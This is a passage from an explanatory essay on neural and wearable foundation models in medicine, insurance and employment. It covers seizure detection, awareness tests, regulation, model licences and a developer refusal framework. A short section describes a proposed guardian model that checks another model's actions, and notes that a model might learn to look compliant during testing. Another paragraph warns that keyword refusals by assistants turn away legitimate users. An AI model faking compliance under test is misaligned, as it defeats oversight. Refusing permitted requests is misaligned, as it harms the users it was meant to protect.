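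Piramidal trained the model on public EEG data and fine-tuned it on recordings from the clinic. Three senior EEG readers and three physicians had labelled thousands of hours of these recordings, agreeing on when each seizure began and where in the brain it occurred. The pilot study used past recordings, so the model's output could not affect anyone's care. The model found about nine in ten seizures.

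The clinic also reports a specificity of 90%, but explains this as nine out of ten flagged events being real seizures, which is precision. If a patient has seizures during 10 of the 1,440 minutes in a day and the model finds nine of those minutes, it would wrongly flag one other minute at 90% precision, but 143 at 90% specificity.

This is a good result if the explanation is right, but the clinic's account omits the number of patients and the hourly false-alarm rate. Both fine-tuning and testing used Cleveland Clinic recordings, so the model may do worse at other hospitals.

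The model was not yet in clinical use in September 2026. Imad Najm, who directs the clinic's epilepsy centre, said in Cleveland Clinic's *Integrating AI Into EEG Evaluation and Epilepsy Care* (2026) that it first needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he hoped would come in the fourth quarter. No approval seems to have been announced by early December. The clinic plans to start on a small scale and then use the model in a central monitoring unit in a new building from early 2027. IntraNerve, which monitors EEG remotely for more than 150 healthcare facilities, is also evaluating Piramidal's technology, according to BriefGlance's *AI for Brainwaves* (2026).

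In the planned unit, the software will monitor every patient and send suspicious recordings to a large central screen, where a technologist will confirm or reject each finding. The clinic expects review time to fall from two or three hours to 10–15 minutes. But checking flagged recordings catches only false alarms, not the one seizure in ten that the model misses. Patients whose recordings never reach the screen could get less attention than they would today. The clinic could prevent this by having staff still check unflagged recordings at set intervals, though the clinic would then save less time.

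In Cleveland Clinic's *Transforming Epilepsy Diagnosis and Treatment Through AI-Enabled Infrastructure* (2026), Najm says the model labels patterns in the EEG but is not trained to explain their cause, recommend treatment or predict outcomes. Physicians make the final decisions. The clinic is also building a data platform that will combine EEG with brain scans and genetic results, and Najm expects later models to use it to recommend treatment and predict outcomes. Those uses would need their own evidence, because the pilot's accuracy figures apply only to detecting and locating seizures.

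Hospitals can already buy other tools. In 2021, the FDA first cleared Ceribell's software for detecting prolonged seizures, Xtalks reports. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared a newer Ceribell program in June 2026. A useful trial of Piramidal's model would compare it with such tools as well as with periodic human checks.

### Hidden awareness in unresponsive patients

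Some people with severe brain injuries cannot move or speak on request but can follow instructions in their minds, a condition called cognitive motor dissociation. To detect it, researchers ask the patient to imagine something, such as playing tennis, and use fMRI or EEG to look for the matching brain activity. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) recounts the first well-known case. In 2006 Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury, and saw activity similar to that of healthy volunteers.

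*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the main multicentre study and covered 353 adults at six centres. The centres used conventional statistics and machine learning, not foundation models. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The 241 included people with some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 who seemed entirely unconscious, 28 (20%) responded. *Can she hear me?* (2026) puts the figure for patients who seem entirely unconscious at up to one in four, which is slightly too high by this study's results.

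A positive result can improve a patient's care. Staff may speak to the patient and look for a way to communicate, and the family may decide to continue treatment. Bodien and colleagues cite earlier research that linked positive results to faster recovery and better outcomes after a year. But a positive result does not show what the patient feels or wants.

A negative result is much less informative, because the tests often miss people who can follow commands. The centres also tested 112 patients who could visibly do so, and found a response on fMRI or EEG in only 43 of them (38%). One likely reason is that the tasks require several minutes of sustained attention. The researchers also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. Even in small groups of healthy volunteers, the tests sometimes detected a response in as few as 70%.

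If the test missed unresponsive patients at the same rate and never gave a false positive, the 60 positive results would imply that about 156 of the 241 patients could follow commands, including 96 of the 181 who tested negative. The real number may be much lower, because patients whose main problem is paralysis may find the mental task easier than those who can barely follow a command at the bedside, so the test might miss fewer of them. But nobody knows how many it misses, so a hospital cannot treat a negative result as evidence that a patient is unaware.

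The 25% figure is also uncertain. The share of positive results ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks. Most patients had survived for months before the test. Only 72 of the 241 were tested within 28 days of their injury, when families may face decisions about life support, and 12 of those 72 (17%) responded.

Bodien and colleagues note that some professional guidelines support using the tests, while others call for more research before they become routine. The European Academy of Neurology's 2020 guideline recommends classifying patients by the highest level of consciousness found by bedside examination, EEG or imaging. A test can therefore raise a patient's diagnosis but not lower it. The later multicentre study strengthens the case for this approach because it found that the tests have a high miss rate.

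A foundation model might detect awareness more reliably, or predict recovery from an ordinary EEG, but past decisions could distort its training data. Suppose doctors had usually withdrawn life support from patients with a certain EEG pattern. Nearly all of them would have died, so a model trained on their records would predict death for the next patient with the pattern. If the hospital then withdrew life support, the patient's death would seem to confirm the prediction. To avoid this, developers would need data from patients who had stayed on treatment long enough to have a chance of recovering.

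### Predicting who will respond to a depression treatment

About half of patients with depression respond to selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the drugs usually tried first. Doctors largely choose antidepressants by trial and error, and each attempt takes weeks. Reliably predicting which drug will work for a patient could spare patients months of illness.

*Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response* (Olbrich, Jaworska and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested a conventional neural network on EEG recordings from 203 patients. The network predicted who would respond to an SSRI with an average accuracy of 79%. But the test set held only 20 patients, from the same sites as the training patients. If a model gets 16 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

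Brain anatomy has proved much less useful. *Predicting Antidepressant Treatment Response From Cortical Structure on MRI* (Poirot, Boucherie and colleagues, 2025) pooled scans of 262 patients from six sites and tested several kinds of model. Balanced accuracy averaged 50.5%, no better than guessing. It rose to 63.9% when the researchers compared only the quarter of patients who improved most with the quarter who improved least. A doctor could not use this result to choose a drug, because doctors don't know before treatment which patients will fall into those two groups.

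Independent tests of models that predict depression treatment outcomes are scarce. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (2026) reviewed seven studies that predicted these outcomes, mostly from brain scans and clinical information combined. It found encouraging results when researchers tested models on data from the same study. For example, one model predicted early response to the SSRI sertraline with 68% accuracy, but it was not tested on an independent group. *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers* acknowledges that no independent study has the EEG, fMRI and blood data needed to check its predictions.

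The link between EEG and drug response is probably real. Olbrich and colleagues cite two simpler EEG markers of drug response that researchers have replicated in independent samples, though doctors do not routinely use either.

Alto Neuroscience tests new drugs on patients selected by biomarkers. In 2024 a trial of its drug ALTO-100, which selected patients by a cognitive marker, failed to reproduce an earlier success, Psychiatric Times reported. For another drug, ALTO-300, the company used an EEG marker to identify likely responders, according to Fierce Biotech. A later trial was due to report in mid-2026, with a final analysis of 200 patients who have the company's chosen biomarker, according to Clinical Trials Arena. A good result would show that the drug helps patients with the biomarker, but not that it fails to help those without it, which an insurer would need to show to justify refusing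 anyone coverage.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide who may have magnetic brain stimulation, an expensive treatment for depression. Half of patients would improve with it, and the model correctly identifies 80% of those who would improve and 80% of those who would not. The insurer would refuse 50 out of 100 patients, and 10 of those 50 would have improved. If the model were only as accurate as the MRI models in Poirot and colleagues' study, about 25 of the 50 would have improved. The insurer's records would not show these mistakes, because the refused patients never have the treatment.

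Even an accurate prediction that a patient will not improve on one treatment does not show that another would work better. A patient with a 30% chance of improving on a treatment may have no better option, and that chance may be well worth taking.

The same kind of score could also widen access. Insurers often pay for magnetic stimulation only after several drugs have failed. If a model predicts that a patient will not respond to another SSRI, the patient could cite the prediction in asking the insurer to waive one of the required drug trials. If the prediction is wrong, the patient misses a drug that would have helped but still gets a recognised treatment. It is therefore reasonable to accept weaker evidence for this use than for a refusal.

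### When there are not enough beds

The principle that no one should be denied care because of a score alone is hard to follow during a shortage. If two patients need the last monitored bed, using a score to give it to one denies it to the other. Without the score, one patient would still go without the bed, and staff would have to choose in some other way, such as by order of arrival.

Suppose a hospital has 10 EEG monitors for 40 patients, eight of whom are having hidden seizures. If staff assign the monitors at random, they will find two of the eight on average. If a model instead ranks all 40 patients from short recordings and places six of the eight in the top 10, staff will find four more. The other two patients lose the one-in-four chance of a monitor that they would have had under random assignment. That is a real loss, but more people would go untreated without the model.

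Given this objection, exclusion by score should not be banned outright. In a genuine shortage, a hospital should be able to use a score to rank patients if it has tested the score on its own patients and found that it works better than its current method. Clinicians should still be able to overrule the ranking, and staff should reassess anyone left waiting. A negative result on an awareness test would not meet this standard, because the test misses too many people who are aware.

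An insurer could argue that money is scarce too, since paying for treatments that do not work raises everyone's premiums. That is a good reason to demand evidence that a treatment works in general, but a weaker reason to refuse one patient because of a poorly tested score, since no other patient is waiting for that course of treatment.

### Medical-device and discrimination rules

In the United States, software that analyses EEG recordings to help diagnose patients is a medical device. Seizure-detection software falls into the FDA's middle risk class, and manufacturers usually get clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the official description of this software, reproduced in RegDataLab's *510(k) K252070*, all output is "subject to verification by qualified user". The FDA can also limit what a company claims. Dina points out that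 the FDA labels Epitel's wireless EEG as a monitor, not a diagnostic.

These safeguards may not cover an insurer's use of a score. Federal law excludes some administrative software from the definition of a medical device, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits. A vendor might therefore need FDA clearance to sell a treatment-response score to psychiatrists, but could argue that it needs none to sell the same score to insurers that use it to approve payments.

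A 2024 rule based on section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. SleepFM's prediction network receives age and sex, so a hospital that used it to guide care would have to check it for this risk. SensorFM doesn't receive age as an input, but its embeddings can reveal a person's age. A hospital might therefore overlook a tool built on them, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

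The EU's AI Act classes AI for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, along with AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. The detailed requirements for these systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, the same postponed date as for hiring systems.

### Laws on AI in coverage decisions

Insurers already use predictive software in decisions about care, though not with neural data. In a 2023 lawsuit, families of Medicare patients alleged that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care too early. The company says the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

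Several states now limit the use of AI when an insurer decides that a treatment is not medically necessary.

| State law | In force from | Limit on denials |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care; a licensed clinician must decide |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, wholly or partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care |
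| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement |

These are all use-based rules, but their wording differs. In Nebraska, an insurer could combine a model's score with a short comment from a reviewer and argue that the score was not the sole basis. The Texas law seems to bar a score from contributing to a denial at all. California also forbids tools that base their output solely on data about groups. An insurer could answer that an EEG score uses the patient's own recording, although the model learned the weights that turn it into a prediction from other people's data.

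California added further rules on 30 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed limits on the use of AI in patient care (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The union-backed bills he signed also limit how AI can override workers, but he vetoed two others that would have protected healthcare workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said the state still needed to regulate AI in healthcare and require human oversight of it.

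State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, and most Americans with health cover through a job are in such plans. Federal rules cover Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare. The agency that runs Medicare said in 2024 that Medicare Advantage insurers may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. In January 2026 the agency began its own pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states, for a list of treatments that includes some nerve stimulators. A clinician must review each refusal, but the companies running the reviews earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse more.

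Human review can also be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. A stronger rule would require the reviewer to state a medical reason for the refusal that is sufficient without the score.

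## What model developers should refuse

US law generally lets a life insurer price a policy using a health score from a watch, and EU law lets an employer use a conscientiousness score that adds almost no information to an interview. A developer can still refuse to support these uses. The effect of refusing depends largely on timing, because a developer loses control of a model once other people have copies.

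### Five points of refusal

A developer can refuse to train on certain data, build certain prediction heads, release the model's weights or embeddings, license the model to certain customers, or answer certain requests to a deployed assistant. The weights are the trained parameters that turn a recording into an embedding, and a prediction head is the small final model, such as a linear probe, that turns the embedding into a score.

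| What the developer refuses | What this can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| To train on certain data | Uses of recordings that the people recorded never agreed to | Scoring those same people with a model trained on others |
| To build a head | A ready-made score for, say, honesty | A customer fitting its own head to embeddings |
| To release weights or embeddings | Outsiders scoring new recordings or searching stored embeddings | Misuse by the developer, or a rival building a similar model |
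| To license a customer | Sales to a known employer for a prohibited use | Purchases through a reseller or under a false description |
| To answer a request | Casual misuse by people with few technical skills | Requests that hide their purpose |

If a model's weights are public, its developer prevents little by refusing to build a classification head for it. The EEG software library braindecode distributes ZUNA, an open EEG model from the company Zyphra, with an untrained classification head that users fit to their own task. A haulage company with some labelled recordings could use it to make a fatigue score, even if Zyphra never built one.

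Withholding weights is more effective, but rivals can copy a published design. Erturk and colleagues could not release Apple's behavioural model, but OpenMHC, a benchmark for wearable health models, now includes a reimplementation that converts a week of hourly values from 19 channels into 256 numbers. Apple's model uses more measurements, and outsiders do not have its training data, so withholding the weights still keeps something valuable from competitors.

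A deployed assistant often has too little information to identify the requests it should refuse. For example, an analyst in a personnel department might upload a table with 50 unlabelled columns of numbers and one column headed "y", then ask for code to predict y. The numbers could be embeddings of employees' watch data and y could be sick leave, but a student doing homework could make the same request.

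Publishing the weights removes the last two options in the table. The developer no longer chooses the customers or sees their requests, so it can rely only on decisions it made before publication and a licence that somebody has to enforce. It also cannot recall the model. braindecode keeps an exact copy of ZUNA so that its software does not depend on Zyphra's page staying unchanged. This is good practice for reproducible research, but it also means Zyphra could not withdraw the model by deleting its own copy.

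### What the licences of released models allow

Some developers license their models for almost any use. According to ilex-hub's *NeuroSTORM (4D Swin + Mamba MAE foundation model for fMRI)*, the weights of this brain-scan model carry the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and does not restrict hiring or insurance decisions. Zyphra's *ZUNA1.1* describes a newer version of the company's EEG model, which runs on a consumer graphics card and carries the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But a disclaimer on the same page limits the software to research use. An employer could argue that the licence overrides the disclaimer, so a developer that wants a research-only model should put that limit in the licence.

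Other developers forbid commercial use, but whether a use is commercial is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. The licence in van Dijk Lab's *BrainLM model* bars both commercial use and sharing modified versions, and ilex-hub lists a non-commercial licence for CortexMAE, another fMRI model. These terms exclude most insurers and employers, but they also exclude a company that wants to build a dementia test for hospitals. A government agency screening its own staff might argue that its use is not commercial.

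REVE's developers instead restrict what users may do. brain-bzh's *Model Card for REVE-base* permits commercial use, but anyone who wants the weights must first agree not to re-identify people, reconstruct their recordings, treat groups unfairly or pass the weights on. The agreement does not mention employment or insurance, so an insurer could argue that charging more for a higher risk is fair treatment. Another clause prohibits "continuous monitoring" and "behavioral profiling" of people, which is too broad. Taken literally, it would stop a hospital from using the model to monitor intensive-care patients for seizures, although the clause's heading, "Biometric Identification", suggests that the developers meant something narrower.

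A clearer clause would name the decisions it restricts. It could forbid using the model's output to hire, rank or dismiss workers, to price or refuse insurance, or to deny treatment, unless the developer has approved that use in writing. This wording would let a hospital use the model to find seizures and prevent an insurer from claiming it had misunderstood the restriction.

Enforcement would still be difficult. REVE's base model had about 25,000 downloads in one month. One user can account for many of these, but a university team could not investigate even a small fraction. Someone who got the weights from an unauthorised copy would never have accepted the agreement, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. There is no public record of a developer enforcing such terms against an employer or insurer.

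Access agreements also inconvenience honest users. Meta, whose EEG benchmark includes REVE, lists the need to register and accept the developers' terms among the benchmark's known limitations. The inconvenience is small if approval is automatic, but then no one checks how applicants plan to use the model.

### Research data and its terms

Developers who train on research recordings inherit the promises made to participants, which vary. Hanley and colleagues describe some agreements that prohibit re-identification or malicious use and others that allow any future research on health and disease, sometimes including commercial research.

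*BrainG3N*, a model of structural brain scans, passes these restrictions on to its users. Its training data came partly from large studies of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and users must agree to follow the studies' terms, do only non-commercial research and not re-identify anyone. *PaPaGei* (2024) is a set of models for optical pulse signals. People who want its training recordings must apply to the data's owners, but anyone can download the models and use them to score new recordings.

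A rule on access can also be looser than participants expect. UK Biobank gives researchers access to its data for health-related work in the public interest. In November 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given de-identified data to companies in the insurance sector, including for tools that predict chronic disease, although it had promised in early publicity that insurers would not get the data. UK Biobank replied that participants had later agreed to health research by private companies. If so, the companies broke no rule, and the problem was that the definition of health research could include building an insurance tool.

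Even clear terms can be enforced only if someone notices a breach. The US National Institutes of Health found that a professor at Cleveland State University had used its controlled genetic data for unapproved research on ancestry and intelligence, and the university dismissed him in 2022, after he had published the work. Late discovery is worse with a foundation model, because deleting the misused recordings does not remove what the model learned from them. REVE's agreement partly addresses this by letting the developers withdraw access or replace the model with a retrained one if a source dataset becomes restricted, but they cannot make people delete the copies they have.

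### The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Companies that run a model on their own servers can control its use more closely. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions about employment, insurance or medical care without human review. It also forbids profiling people by their personal traits or biometric data, and inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that harm people's rights in employment, healthcare or insurance.

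Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review output in these fields and customers to disclose that they use AI. The company said these requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses, so it is unclear whether they would cover an employer that used the model internally to rank applicants.

Human review does not make a score valid. A manager can meet a review requirement by reading a meaningless honesty score before rejecting an applicant, which does not help the applicant. OpenAI's ban on profiling is more useful here because it could cover the score itself. But these policies apply only to each company's own services, so an employer can avoid them by running an open EEG model on its own computer.

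Since January 2026, ChatGPT and Claude have let some users connect data from Apple Health, and Google has built an AI health coach for Fitbit users. These products are designed to answer people's questions about their own data, but a manager could collect exported files from staff and upload them. There seems to be no published test of how the assistants respond when an employer or insurer asks them to judge someone else's recordings. A written policy is weak evidence of what an assistant will do.

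### Safeguards at the training stage

Hanley and colleagues propose safeguards that developers of brain models could adopt now. They focus on training data and mostly leave aside the harms of particular uses.

They want consent forms for new recordings to say plainly that a developer may use the data to train a general-purpose model, and that others may adapt the model for commercial or non-medical purposes. For old recordings, developers should read the original consent terms and avoid any dataset whose participants could not have expected these uses, unless they obtain further authorisation or have a strong justification. Researchers have violated such expectations before. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research and later learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins.

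When a developer combines datasets, Hanley and colleagues recommend following the strictest terms among them for the time being. This has large consequences for a model like REVE, which was pretrained on 92 datasets. If each dataset independently had just a 2% chance of carrying a ban on commercial use, the chance that at least one did would be:

1 − 0.98⁹² ≈ 84%

Developers of large pooled models would therefore usually have to accept a non-commercial licence, drop some datasets or ask for new permission. Dropping a few is probably best when a model has dozens of sources, although the datasets with strict terms may be the only ones that cover some rare diseases.

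Hanley and colleagues also ask developers to test whether their models leak training data, and to document which inferences become possible when a model combines several types of data. If the risks are poorly understood, developers should offer controlled access instead of open weights, even if this prevents some beneficial uses. To limit bias, developers should test accuracy by group before and after fine-tuning, and restrict deployment until they resolve any systematic gap. One EEG model for detecting Parkinson's disease, for example, was 81% accurate for men and 64% accurate for women.

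Hanley and colleagues also want developers to state what they will give back to the hospitals and communities that supplied the data, such as cheaper access. They advise against making individual payments the norm, since these could press poorer people to sell data they would rather keep private. They ask developers to publish their reasons for choosing open or controlled release, and propose standing forums where patients, disabled people, scientists and companies review such choices.

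These are sensible minimum standards, but they mainly protect the people whose recordings trained the model. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a university that openly releases a model intended for medical diagnosis, which a surveillance company then adapts to track employees' stress. Even if everyone in the training data had explicitly agreed to commercial and non-medical uses, the monitored employees would be no better off, because nobody asked for their consent.

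### A duty of loyalty to the person measured

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) proposes that brain-reading systems should owe their users the duties that doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. The duty of loyalty would bar a system from putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's. The duty of care would require competent design, testing and monitoring, and the duty of confidentiality would limit who receives the data. The paper's main reason is that users cannot check how a model interprets their brain signals, so they depend on it as a client depends on an expert.

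Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest building these duties into the software with a second, "guardian" model, which would check every action or data transfer the main model proposed and block any that breached a duty. In a fatigue headset, it could let a warning reach the driver but stop the recording from going to the personnel department. They accept that such safeguards "can be modified under financial pressure" and that a model might learn to look compliant during testing, so they also call for outside inspection and legal remedies.

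The proposal fits brain–computer interfaces well, because the device is usually meant to help the person wearing it. But in gatekeeping decisions, the customer is often the employer or insurer. A railway that bought a headset would want reports on its drivers, and loyalty to the drivers might rule out those reports. Lawmakers would have to say whose interests come first, as they do for doctors whom employers hire to examine workers. If the model's weights were open, a guardian model could not enforce that decision, because a customer could remove the guardian model.

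Loyalty to each user can also hurt other users. If a healthy customer asked a loyal assistant whether to show her excellent health score to an insurer, it should probably say yes, because she would get a discount. But if all healthy customers did this, insurers would assume that anyone who withheld a score was less healthy and charge them more. A duty to individual users cannot solve this, so limits on insurers would still be necessary.

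### Charters and seals

Industry charters ask companies to commit to more than the law requires. Signatories of the European Brain Council's non-binding *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies* (2025) agree to prevent applications that put people under surveillance or evaluate them without prior consent. The charter's definition of neural data is unusually broad and includes information that neurotechnology obtains indirectly from movement, heart rate or skin conductance. Under this definition, a company that combined EEG with pulse readings would have to treat the pulse readings as protected too.

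Agence de la biomédecine's *French charter for the responsible development of neurotechnologies* has a similar commitment on surveillance, and its signatories also promise to give up uses that are likely to harm people. Both charters rely heavily on prior consent, so if a driver signs a consent form because she needs the job, the company could monitor her without clearly breaking either surveillance commitment.

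The European Brain Council's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* announces a voluntary label based on the Council's charter, starting with a closed pilot for selected organisations. The seal could help a hospital or employer choose between vendors if independent assessors checked actual contracts and uses, but it would add little to the charter if they checked only a company's written principles. Companies that sell honesty scores to employers are unlikely to apply.

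In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics recommended stronger action by governments. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group wants EU data-protection law to cover inferences drawn from neural data, and wants people protected from disproportionate control when institutions use such inferences in consequential decisions. Until lawmakers act, developers need a way to judge individual requests.

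### Four questions for a developer

A developer can test a request by asking four questions:

1. Has someone validated the trait in people like those the customer will score?
2. Does the decision require it?
3. Can the person decline without penalty?
4. Can the person contest the result?

Validation means testing the model on the same kind of device and a similar population, and comparing its results with information the customer already has. It should be stricter when errors would do people more harm.

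A decision does not require a trait if the trait is irrelevant to it or if the customer could easily and directly measure what it needs. Penalties for declining can include a higher price, a manager's suspicion or the loss of a job. A person needs an independent measurement of the trait to contest a result.

If the trait is not validated or not needed, the developer should refuse. Consent does not make an invalid score accurate, and an appeal is a poor remedy for measuring a trait unnecessarily. If the trait is validated and needed but people cannot decline or contest the score, the developer should set conditions that let them do both. If no conditions can achieve this, it should refuse, except that serious danger to other people can justify a compulsory measurement, as it does for pilots' eyesight. Developers can apply these criteria less strictly when people ask about their own data, since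 those people have chosen the measurement and can ignore the result.

The developer will rarely know all the answers, so it should require customers to answer in writing and make those answers part of the contract. A customer that later used a fatigue alert to dismiss drivers would be in breach. A developer planning to publish weights cannot do this, so it has to consider before release what the least scrupulous likely user would do.

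### Eight requests

| Request | What decides it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A manager asks which employees may be pregnant, using their watch data | No legitimate decision requires it | Refuse |
| An employer wants conscientiousness scores for applicants | No good evidence of validity, and better tests exist | Refuse |
| An insurer wants to price long-term care cover using dementia risk from a night's sleep recording | No validation in ordinary applicants | Refuse for now |
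| A railway wants an EEG headset that warns tired drivers | Danger to passengers, but drivers cannot freely decline | Allow with conditions |
| A hospital wants the average sleep of its night staff to plan rotas | No decision about an individual, but small groups can reveal one | Allow with conditions |
| A customer asks an assistant to summarise her step counts for a life insurer | She is asking about her own data, but may feel pressed to share it | Allow with conditions |
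| A watch owner asks whether her readings justify a blood-pressure check | A cuff can settle it | Allow |
| A driver asks for help disputing a fatigue score | The request helps him contest a decision | Allow |

The pregnancy request is easy to judge, because the objection to it does not depend on accuracy.

The case for refusing is much less clear for dementia. SleepFM ranks sleep-clinic patients well by dementia risk, and long-term care insurers already ask about health. If an insurer validated the score in its own applicants, those applicants still could not disprove a prediction, but the main dispute would be whether healthy people should subsidise those at high risk. Lawmakers are better placed than a model developer to settle that, though a developer could still choose not to sell the score.

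The developer should supply the railway only if the headset keeps no recording and an alert leads to a rest or an alertness test, never directly to discipline. The railway should also run a trial with volunteers first. If EEG adds nothing to the railway's existing safeguards, the developer should refuse, because the drivers cannot decline to wear the headset.

The hospital's request looks harmless because it concerns only an average. But suppose eight nurses on a ward sleep an average of 6.5 hours, and after one leaves, the other seven average 6.7 hours. If the others' sleep has not changed, a manager can work out how long the departed nurse slept:

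8 × 6.5 − 7 × 6.7 = 5.1 hours

The developer should therefore set a minimum group size, have someone outside the hospital hold the data and keep managers from learning who took part. It should also check the watch's estimates against sleep diaries, because watches can record lying still as sleep.

In the life-insurance request, the assistant would be working for the customer. It should report totals she can check, leave out any inferred diagnosis and tell her if the file contains more than the insurer asked for. If the insurer charges people more for not sharing, refusing to help would not remove that penalty. She would probably send the data anyway, perhaps by uploading the whole file.

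The driver's request shows why refusing by keyword is dangerous. An assistant that declined every question mentioning EEG and dismissal would turn away the driver, whom the refusal was meant to protect, while his employer might still have its own analysts.

### Objections to refusal

One objection is that developers should not make public policy, because voters cannot remove a technology company's managers the way they can remove legislators who write bad insurance laws. The objection is serious when one company controls data that nobody else can match, as Google does with its watch recordings, because its refusal can then have almost the same effect as a ban.

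But a developer that sells a score to insurers has also made a choice with public consequences. It usually knows more than the buyer or the legislature about where its model fails, so it has good grounds to refuse when a trait has not been validated. It has less authority on contested questions of fairness, such as pricing for dementia. On those questions, it should publish its reasons and submit them to outside review. The forums that Hanley and colleagues propose would be useful for this.

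Another objection is that refusal sends customers to less careful developers. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how likely the customer is to find a substitute. Suppose a careful developer's score would wrongly reject 100 suitable applicants, a careless rival's would reject 150 and a structured interview would reject 50. If the careful developer refuses and the employer turns to the rival with probability q, the expected number of wrongful rejections is:

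150q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 100q

Refusal reduces the harm if q is below 50%. For wearables, few rivals have enough data to build an equally good model, so refusal can greatly reduce the harm. For EEG, an employer can download several capable models, so one developer's refusal may barely delay that employer.

However, the calculation leaves out the effect of a sale on other buyers. If a well-known company sells personality scores, employers who would not have trusted an obscure vendor may decide that the method works. The argument for selling is also weaker when the score is invalid, because a careful developer cannot make it much better than a rival's.

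The objection about lost safety and medical benefits is strongest against broad refusals. Non-commercial licences can keep useful tools out of hospitals, and controlled access favours institutions with lawyers to handle the paperwork. A missed seizure can injure a patient, just as a wrong fatigue score can lead to a driver losing her job. The objection is therefore a good reason to refuse particular uses instead of whole models. A developer could license an EEG encoder to an intensive-care unit that tests it on its own patients and keeps checking unflagged recordings, but refuse to license it to an insurer that wants to use it to deny those patients further care.
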